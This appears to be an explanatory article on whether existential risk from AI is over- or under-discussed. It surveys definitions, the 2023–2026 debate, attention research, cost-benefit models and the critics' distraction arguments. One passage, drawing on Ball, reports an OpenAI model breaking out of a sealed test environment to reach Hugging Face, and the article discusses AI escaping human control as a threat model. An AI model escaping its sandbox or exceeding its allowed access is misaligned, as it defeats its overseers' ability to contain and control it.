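# Is existential risk from AI discussed too much or too little?

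## What the dispute is about and how it began

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will drive humanity extinct or permanently ruin its prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists have written about it for decades, mostly for small audiences. In 2023, a few months after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public, the subject made front pages and drew the attention of heads of government. People began to argue about how much attention the risk should get, as well as how serious it was. Some critics say people talk too much about AI destroying humanity, while others say the risk still gets far less research, funding and legislation than it deserves.

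The complaints that existential risk from AI is discussed too much or too little can each mean several things. A person who calls extinction talk "overdone" may mean that it draws attention away from other problems, that it is false, or that it is good advertising for AI companies, and evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. The terms "existential", "catastrophic" and "systemic" also cause confusion because each has several meanings in this debate.

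### The terms

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The usual AI example is a system that escapes human control and permanently takes power from humanity. Extinction is one of Bostrom's four classes. In the others, humanity survives but never develops very far, develops in an irreparably bad way, or does well and later ruins its prospects. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) accordingly include a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove, which need not kill many people.

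A catastrophic risk threatens harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, but humanity would survive it. Grey and Segerie put the threshold at roughly 10% of the world's population, which is now over 800 million people, and give the Black Death as a historical case. A pandemic engineered with the help of AI would be a future case. Lawmakers use the term for much smaller events. Under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if an advanced AI model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Two people who both warn of "catastrophic risk from AI" may therefore be worried about quite different things.

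Bostrom drew the line at recovery using an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the step from peace to 99% as the greater loss. He held that the step from 99% to 100% is far greater, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. Anyone who gives less weight to people not yet born will see a smaller difference between catastrophic and existential risk, and will probably want a smaller difference in how much attention each gets.

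A systemic risk arises from interactions among many AI systems and institutions, rather than from one system failing on its own. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) gives the example of a monoculture, in which hundreds of applications run on the same underlying model and a single flaw can disrupt them all at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, uses the term for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as changes in the labour market. The EU AI Act has its own legal definition. In the European Commission's *Article 3* text, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, rights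 or society.

Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as bias, fraud, deepfakes, surveillance and lost jobs. For example, a hiring program may mark down applicants from one group. Grey and Segerie point to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. These cases establish that the harms are real, but a count of reports doesn't show how common they are. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on frequency and severity were limited even for well-documented abuses, such as scams and sexual images made without consent. Many writers call such harms "near-term". In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to the label because bias and inequality will be around for a long time. They also note that some ethics researchers use "existential" for threats to the existence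 of a particular person or community, which can also cause misunderstanding.

Present harms can also contribute to existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and other smaller harms could add up, weakening institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this gradual kind of existential risk "accumulative". Some definitions exclude it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event.

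### From 2014 to 2026

Alan Turing warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take control, but newspapers paid little attention to the idea for a long time. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the UK press for articles that mentioned both AI and existential risk. The earliest dated from 2007, and there were only about 200 by June 2023. The main events in the dispute are these:

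- In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what could happen once machines much cleverer than people begin to design machines of their own.
- In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that drew more than 27,000 signatures by early May, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.
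- On 30 May 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), leading scientists and the heads of the major AI companies signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
- In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial which, as Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, report, had the title "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".
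- In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book-length case for halting work on superintelligence worldwide.
- In September 2026, as VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reported, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and senior colleagues agreed in public.

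The replies in 2023 came quickly. The pause letter had cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, and nine days later the paper's authors distanced themselves from the campaign. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations. Within a day of the extinction statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) questioned whether the threat was as pressing as the pandemic then under way or the nuclear danger from the war in Ukraine. Price and Connelly, both of whom have directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticized *Nature* from the other side, calling it irresponsible for such an influential journal to dismiss a danger that some of the field's leading scientists took seriously.

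### Seven claims

People who call extinction talk overdone make at least one of four claims.

- The talk crowds out present harms. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, so extinction takes up room that other problems need. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise science fiction dressed up as science and "focus our attention on problems of today". This is a claim about cause and effect, which researchers can test.
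- The talk exaggerates the danger. Perhaps AI could never do such a thing, or not soon, or the probabilities that people attach to it have no evidence behind them. This claim could be true even if the talk had never cost present harms a single headline.
- The talk helps the AI companies. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and rules written with that danger in mind may suit the largest firms. Critics were still making this charge against Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026, as VandeHei and Allen reported. It concerns who gains, and a warning can be profitable and correct.
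- Everyone has heard it, so more talk adds little. This is a claim about the next article or speech and leaves open whether the earlier ones were worthwhile. Somebody who thinks extinction quite likely could hold it.

Those who call the risks neglected make three claims of their own.

- Few people and little money work on the risks. The measure here is effort, which can stay small while talk grows. Grey and Segerie reproduce grades from summer 2025 in which none of seven AI companies scored above D for its planning on existential safety. The Future of Life Institute awarded those grades, and as the organiser of the pause letter it is hardly a neutral examiner.
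- Public concern has not become law. Bengio and colleagues, on evidence up to December 2025, described the companies' management of AI risk as largely voluntary, with a small number of jurisdictions beginning to make some practices compulsory. California's act is one exception, so the claim has to be about how little law there is.
- Slow and systemic risks hardly get a hearing. Kasirzadeh argues that the conventional discussion concentrates on abrupt disasters and often neglects the gradual path. The complaint is as much against people who warn of a sudden AI takeover as against people who dismiss them.

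### Who makes which claim

Press accounts often describe two camps, "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Bristow and colleagues call this a caricature and list many positions that fit neither. Their list is a useful corrective, but they don't count how many people hold each view, and they withheld some references to protect individuals, so parts of it are hard to check.

AI ethics researchers, who study bias, privacy, working conditions and the power of technology companies, are the main source of the crowding-out claim. They often make the claims about exaggeration and company interest too. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four signatories of the Stochastic Parrots statement, told Reuters that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks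 AI poses today* describes a paper in which academic ethicists make a similar complaint, partly against reporters who invite predictions of disaster. Most of these researchers want more regulation. Gebru and colleagues, for example, asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

Sceptics about AI's capabilities mainly argue that talk of existential risk is exaggerated. Some are also ethics researchers, and Bristow and colleagues illustrate their attitude with the nickname "spicy autocorrect" for large language models. Others have no particular interest in ethics but doubt that the technology can do what its makers promise. Their case depends on the state of the technology, so it can become outdated. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence that is now a year old, that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently but were improving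 in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

Opponents of regulation share two claims with the ethics researchers but draw the opposite conclusion. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejected the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity and warned that big companies would use the fear to win rules that shut out competitors. Supporters of "effective accelerationism", a movement for building AI as fast as possible, argue much the same. Ethics researchers who think extinction talk serves the companies may ask for tougher rules on the products those companies sell today, while Andreessen's readers may ask for fewer rules overall.

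The safety community, meaning people who work on preventing dangerous behaviour by advanced AI, makes most of the claims about neglect, but its members disagree about strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence, whereas Anthropic's staff are trying to build very capable systems safely. According to Chivers's summary in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon complained on leaving Anthropic that it believed itself the only responsible laboratory and was therefore racing to build such systems first. Members also disagree about the danger itself, with some expecting a sudden takeover and others a slow loss of human influence, and about how to talk to people outside the community. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, told CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious",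 a remark that Kasirzadeh cites as typical of the split. But Bristow and colleagues found that some people in the safety community criticise others in it for dismissing harms short of extinction.

### Where the claims conflict

Most of the claims on one list are compatible with most of those on the other. Extinction could fill the news while very few people work on preventing it, since an article costs much less than a research programme. The warnings could help the companies and still produce no law, which is roughly what one would expect if the companies gain prestige and investment. Dramatic takeover stories could be exaggerated while the gradual path goes unexamined. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, accept that AI could bring disaster and also want more discussion of present harms, and Price and Connelly thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about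 two things at once. They may be right about individuals, but that does not settle whether newspapers and parliaments manage it, and a limited budget can force a choice even on people who care about both.

The two claims that conflict most sharply are that people exaggerate the risk and that too few people work on it. If the chance of AI escaping control is close to nil, a tiny research field may be large enough. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the dispute to disagreement about that chance. The safety community generally expects that uncontrollable AI will become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers tend to regard the odds as negligible for the foreseeable future. Still, both claims can be true. If a campaigner puts the chance of extinction at 50% and the right figure is 2%, the campaigner has exaggerated enormously, but a 2% chance could still justify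 far more work than is being done.

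## What would count as too much or too little attention

Anyone who says that extinction gets too much attention is comparing the current amount with the right amount, but people in the dispute rarely say what the right amount is. There are at least three ways to set it. One can ask whether attention to extinction takes attention from other problems (crowding out), whether it matches how likely and how bad the outcome is (proportion), or whether a little more of it would do more good than the same effort elsewhere (marginal value). The answers can differ, partly because "attention" covers newspaper articles, research money and time in parliament, which don't always rise and fall together.

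### Crowding out

Much of the theory behind the crowding-out complaint comes from sociology. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource for which social problems compete. They compete in "public arenas", which, according to *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, include legislatures, courts, the news media, the research community and private foundations. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, because a newspaper has only so much space and a foundation only so much money. Unless capacity grows, an issue that gets onto the agenda will therefore probably push another one off, as *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) explains. A few problems get a great deal of attention, most get almost none, and the harm a problem does only partly explains how much it gets.

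Nisbet and Huge give an example. In September 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen sent taco shells to a laboratory, which found traces of StarLink, a genetically modified maize that US regulators had approved only for animal feed. Food companies recalled millions of boxes, and press coverage of plant biotechnology reached a historic peak. But the story broke during a very close presidential race, and the disputed Florida vote count overshadowed any political fallout. Polls found that public concern stayed minimal, and regulation changed little, if at all.

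The model predicts that something will drop off the agenda, but not what. If an article about extinction replaces one about a new phone, coverage of present harms hasn't shrunk. Capacity can also grow, for instance when a newspaper hires more technology reporters. A count of extinction articles therefore can't show that they crowded out other coverage unless we also know what the newspaper would have printed otherwise.

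Attention can fade for other reasons too. Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in American public life. At first, only some experts and interest groups are alarmed by a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. People gradually learn that a real solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices from those who benefit from the way things are. They get discouraged or bored, and by then a newer issue has usually arrived. The old problem then gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest, though still more on average than before its discovery.

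Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it hurts a minority, if its causes benefit a majority or a powerful few, and if it isn't exciting, or no longer is. Many present harms of AI fit that description. A biased hiring program hurts the applicants it marks down and saves the employer money, and reports about it stop being exciting after the first few. Interest in it could fade even if nobody mentioned extinction. So if coverage of present harms fell after the warnings of 2023, that would not show that the warnings caused the fall.

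A psychological version of the crowding-out idea is the "finite pool of worry", a phrase coined by the Princeton professor Elke Weber. The hypothesis is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so as they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually good test because a huge new threat arrived within weeks, and researchers could see what happened to people's worry about an older one, climate change.

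Attention to climate change did fall. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) analysed all the links that people in the United States shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of climate content dropped by 80% in spring 2020 and recovered only briefly, during that autumn's wildfires. In Britain, the share of tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%, according to *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021).

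Worry fell much less. Evensen and colleagues also surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Their ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even during a lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world, while 33% chose COVID-19.

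A larger project reached a similar result. For *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues collected about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, following six cities through the first months of the pandemic. In the published paper, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), they concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber, who named the hypothesis, was a co-author.

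Some evidence points the other way. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) covers nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. Expressions of fear and anxiety in tweets about the climate became rarer when COVID-19 surged, most strongly in 2020. But the people tweeting about the climate during a surge may not have been the same people as before it, so a survey that returns to the same respondents is better evidence about worry. It is also easy to confuse worry with attention. WRVO's *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022) describes a study that started from the theory of finite worry but reportedly found a fall in attention.

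In the early results from Sisco and colleagues, attention to climate change and terrorism fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but attention to unemployment and the economy rose, presumably because the pandemic was worsening both. Threats that people see as connected may gain attention together. Because extinction and present harms are both stories about AI, they could compete for the same reporters or bring readers to each other, and studies of a pandemic can't show which.

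### Proportion

Proof of crowding out would still leave open whether the exchange was a bad one. A hospital that postpones hip operations during an epidemic has crowded something out and may have been right to. To judge that, one needs some measure of how much each problem matters, and the usual one is expected loss:

expected loss = probability of the harm × size of the harm

A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected loss of 80 million lives. A 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of them has an expected loss of 40 million. By this measure, extinction deserves twice as much attention as the smaller catastrophe. But if the chance of extinction is 0.1%, its expected loss is 8 million, and the smaller catastrophe deserves five times as much attention as extinction. These figures include only people who are alive now.

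Money spent on a risk that nobody can reduce is wasted, so a sensible budget depends on how much spending would reduce the risk as well as on the expected loss. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, tries to take this into account. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to a person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head (about $85,000). If the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could sensibly pay 5–10% of their income every year to remove it. Because spending would remove only part of the risk, the sensible amount is lower than that.

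In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. They do best when the last dollar they spend on safety is worth as much to them as the last dollar they consume. This gives

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the $10 million divided by a year's consumption per person, $56,000, which comes to about 180. With deliberately cautious figures for the other two terms, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

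For the full calculation Jones assumed a risk of 1% if nobody spends anything, arriving after 10 years. Money could remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Future generations counted for nothing. The best choice was then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would bring the risk down from 1% to 0.67%. The answer moves a good deal when one assumption changes:

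| Change to the main assumptions | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2%, not 1% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3 |
| The risk arrives after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2 |
| Future people, as many as are alive today, also count | 29.5 |

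Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the assumptions together, with the risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. That happens when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1% and the other main assumptions stay the same, optimal spending is also zero. By Jones's approximate formula, spending starts to be worthwhile at a risk of about 0.33%.

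Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. The weakest part of the calculation is how much safety spending lowers the risk of extinction. Nobody has measured this, so the figures are assumptions, and the model doesn't specify what the money would buy. But the result doesn't depend on trillions of future people, and a 1% risk is well below the median of 5% or 10% in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. Jones's conclusion is hard to avoid for anyone who accepts a risk of about 1% and thinks money can reduce it, though someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 can use the same model to argue for spending nothing.

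Huw Price, one of the two Cambridge academics who criticised *Nature*'s editorial, draws on safety engineering. He argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms apply this principle when they treat many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

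Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned against launching in cold weather, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual rate at about 1 in 100. For AI, where everyone's life could be at stake, Price suggests a stricter comparison with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the whole species. People who want to set the danger aside therefore have much more to prove than people who want it taken seriously, because they have to show that it is extremely improbable.

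The two approaches lead to different conclusions about a risk of 1 in 1,000. That is 10,000 times higher than Price's limit, yet under Jones's main assumptions it justifies no spending. Perhaps the first few research groups would achieve far more per dollar than Jones's formula allows, which would justify some spending. But Price's principle only identifies which risks deserve serious attention, so it is almost no help to a government deciding whether that means ten researchers or 5% of GDP.

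### Objections to the arithmetic

The most common objection is that nobody knows the probability. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that doing nothing is also a choice, which people have to make with whatever rough estimates they have. That is true, but as Price acknowledges, those engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody has yet built the kind of AI that the extinction warnings are about. People can still use the expected-loss formula when the probability is uncertain. For example, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2% can treat it as 1%. But reasonable people will put in different numbers and get very different budgets, and they can't use the formula to determine who is right.

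Another objection is that tiny probabilities can outweigh everything else when the stakes are large enough. Suppose the future could hold 10,000 trillion people. A one-in-a-billion chance of preventing their existence then has an expected loss of 10 million lives, which is more than most disasters in history have killed. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. Price thinks the problem is real but doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. This is a fair answer for the total risk, but it works less well for a single donation or research project, which might lower that risk by only one part in a billion.

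The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the other half of the formula, the size of the loss. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that calculations about humanity's long future often greatly overstate the value of reducing existential risk, because they overlook the risks that will remain in later centuries. In a simple version of the argument, every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and every century that humanity survives is equally valuable. The expected number of centuries still to come is

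(1 − r) / r

If existential risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. A project that halves the risk for this century only, from 20% to 10%, would raise the expected number to 4.5, a gain of half a century. Even removing this century's risk entirely would gain only one century, because the risk in every later century would remain. That is valuable, but far less than the millions of years that some advocates have in mind.

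The usual reply is that the present is a "time of perils", meaning that if humanity gets through the next century or so, the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there. In that case, surviving now could secure an enormous future. Thorstad responds that this is a strong claim and that people who rely on it need to argue for it. A pessimist who expects every century to be dangerous has less reason to value reducing this century's risk than an optimist who expects later centuries to be safe.

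Thorstad's objection is a serious problem for arguments that rest on the value of all later generations, like the one Bostrom took from Parfit. It has little effect on Jones's main result, which counts only the remaining years of people alive now. Jones notes that other existential risks could be included in the model through the discount rate, but would hardly change the answer if they are small.

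### Marginal value

A donor with $1 million to give away, or a researcher choosing a field, mostly needs to know what the next dollar or year of work would achieve. In effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, people often split that question into three factors:

good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the good done by solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved when resources rise by 1%. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar raises resources. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves good done per dollar, so the formula is true by definition, and people disagree only about the numbers that go into it.

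Suppose one field receives $100 million a year and another receives $10 billion. An extra $1 million raises the first budget by 1% and the second by 0.01%. If the problems are equally important and equally tractable, the money does 100 times as much good in the smaller field. The larger field is the better choice only if its importance multiplied by its tractability is more than 100 times that of the smaller field.

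This comparison assumes that a 1% increase in resources produces the same progress in a small field as in a large one, which may be wrong. A very small field may have nobody to hire, so extra money achieves little at first. A field may also be small because the problem is imaginary or nobody can do anything about it, in which case its neglect is no reason to fund it.

A field can become much less neglected and still be underfunded. Suppose a field grows from $10 million to $100 million a year. An extra $1 million used to raise its budget by 10% and now raises it by only 1%, so the field is a tenth as neglected as it was. Whether it has enough depends on how it compares with other fields. Under the same assumption about progress, a fixed total does the most good when each field's budget is proportional to its importance multiplied by its tractability. If that product is a tenth as large for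 the growing field as for one that receives $10 billion, the growing field should receive $1 billion. It has only a tenth of that, so an extra dollar does ten times as much good there as in the larger field. A critic who says funding has already grown tenfold and a researcher who says it should grow tenfold again may both be right.

News coverage is a poor substitute for these budget figures. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea by recording 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Activity in a policy area usually peaked when public concern did or soon afterwards, but in the areas where they could make the comparison, it was on average 66% higher after the busiest decade than before it. Someone who followed only the headlines would have missed much of that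 later work. In the StarLink affair, by contrast, coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record but regulation hardly changed.

Peters and Hogwood acknowledge that their measure is limited, since a reorganised office may go on doing exactly what it did before. Still, a reorganisation is a closer measure of work done than a newspaper article is. Also, even if everyone has heard the warnings and another article would add little, we could still learn a lot from another research project.

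An invented case shows how the three standards can lead to different conclusions. Last year a newspaper ran 40 articles on present harms from AI and none on extinction. This year it runs 30 on present harms and 60 on extinction, and its editors say they dropped the other ten to make room. Research on preventing extinction receives $100 million but would receive $1 billion if funding were proportional to the risk. By the crowding-out standard, the newspaper gives extinction too much attention if the ten lost articles were worth more than the ones that replaced them. By the standard of proportion, the research gets too little money. By the standard of marginal value, a sixty-first article on extinction would probably add little, while another $1 million for research could add a lot.

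If the newspaper added pages instead of dropping articles, its coverage crowded nothing out. But if the risk of extinction is only one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives, worth $80 million at the value US agencies place on a life. The research would then already cost more than it could save among people alive today, even if few researchers work on it.

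## The arguments that extinction talk distracts, exaggerates and serves the companies

Critics have complained since at least 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, mostly in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, which leave little room to spell out each step. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates the complaint as premises and a conclusion, and examines whether each premise is true. One of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and campaigns on existential risk. That is a reason to examine the paper's evidence closely, and parts of it are thin. But the restatement makes it much easier to see which facts the critics' argument depends on.

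### What the critics say

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued, according to Swoboda and colleagues, that doomsday stories feed a race between nations to build AI, which brings the companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. Its other main complaint was that these stories let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules. Price and Connelly quote the editorial's conclusion: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

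Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, is more concerned with who takes the blame. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru complained that AI executives market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable ones, and that they lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Gebru calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Moskovitz (2026) quoted Gebru's remark in a *WIRED* interview that when a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly, not why it decided to collapse.

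Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who signed the Stochastic Parrots statement), told *El País* in 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". Mitchell said that concentrating on it "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills (2026) in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but that the focus on it is "stealing all the attention". He wants policies that encourage employers to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and more thought about what AI is doing to schools and could do for health care. He expects that if the panic about AI settles on extinction, people won't be able to talk about anything else.

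Mitchell's complaint is weaker if extinction is fairly likely. Mollick's is much less affected, so showing that the danger is real isn't enough to answer it. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take a similar position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but argue that extreme optimism and extreme pessimism both get in the way of governing AI well.

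### The four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues find four alleged effects in complaints like these. Talk of existential risk supposedly:

- increases hype about AI and investment in it
- helps technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation
- leads AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks
- leads politicians to write laws for future AI and not for the AI in use today

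A further premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI does today. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion that the talk distracts has to reject a premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

Funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT led to both the investment and the warnings, because it excited investors and the rapid development that followed worried people. Later figures fit this explanation, since companies growing as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic can attract investors without warning of extinction. Together the two were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by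 July 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Swoboda and colleagues also point out that some warnings are about people using AI to make biological weapons, and don't portray AI as all-powerful. This reply is weaker, because many other warnings do. Wright (2026), in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*, reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the announcement mentioned "superhuman systems that can hack anything", words that a salesperson could also use.

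The claim that chief executives run the policy debate is weaker than the claim that the debate is too narrow. Executives are prominent in it, but academics, politicians and campaigners signed the extinction statement too. Swoboda and colleagues argue that executives are prominent because they already had money and power. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing risks down. The events of September 2026 don't fit the claim about executives very well either, since a departing researcher, Coxon, started that round of the debate, though Coxon is another technologist. The ethicists whose paper the University of Washington publicised blame "spotlight-seeking luminaries" as well as industry leaders for monopolising the discussion, and Mollick complained to Mills that "it's all tech people talk", with hardly anything from workers and managers.

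The evidence on whether companies steer discussion towards the future is poor on both sides. In 2023 an article in Scientific American accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Against this, Swoboda and colleagues offer two anecdotes. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers also alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety, which suggests that the company wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. Neither anecdote rules much out, because a company can apologise for a bad product and silence its employees while still talking about the distant future.

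The science writer Philip Ball (2026) gives a more recent example in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Engineers meant to test an OpenAI model in a sealed environment, but it found a way to reach the data platform Hugging Face. Many news reports said the model had "gone rogue". OpenAI commissioned an outside report, which called the AI agents "coordinators" and "recruiters", as if they were staff. Ball cites Melanie Mitchell, who says the engineers had turned off safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The wording of the reports makes the company look less responsible than it was. But the incident had already happened, so the example supports Gebru's complaint about blame better than the claim that companies change the subject to the future.

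As for politicians, Swoboda and colleagues noted that California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The veto is now weaker evidence, because in 2025 California passed the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, which is about catastrophic risk. But that law did not replace the ones on deepfakes.

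### From the effects to distraction

Even if all four effects are real, efforts to address present harms might not suffer. New investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. If companies win the right to regulate themselves, people who fear biased hiring programs and people who fear an AI takeover both lose. Some policies also serve both groups. Brauner and Chan point out in TIME that independent audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch AI systems that subvert human control.

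Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and toxic material from training data could make a system fairer, but on some views of existential risk it would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. A laboratory or regulator with a fixed budget would have to choose between fairness work and work to prevent a takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on Grunewald to judge whether attention to present harms has fallen. In a 2023 reply to the critics, Grunewald found that Google searches related to AI ethics had grown or held steady while extinction was in the news, and that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Grunewald for "suggestive" evidence that attention to existential risk can increase attention to other risks.

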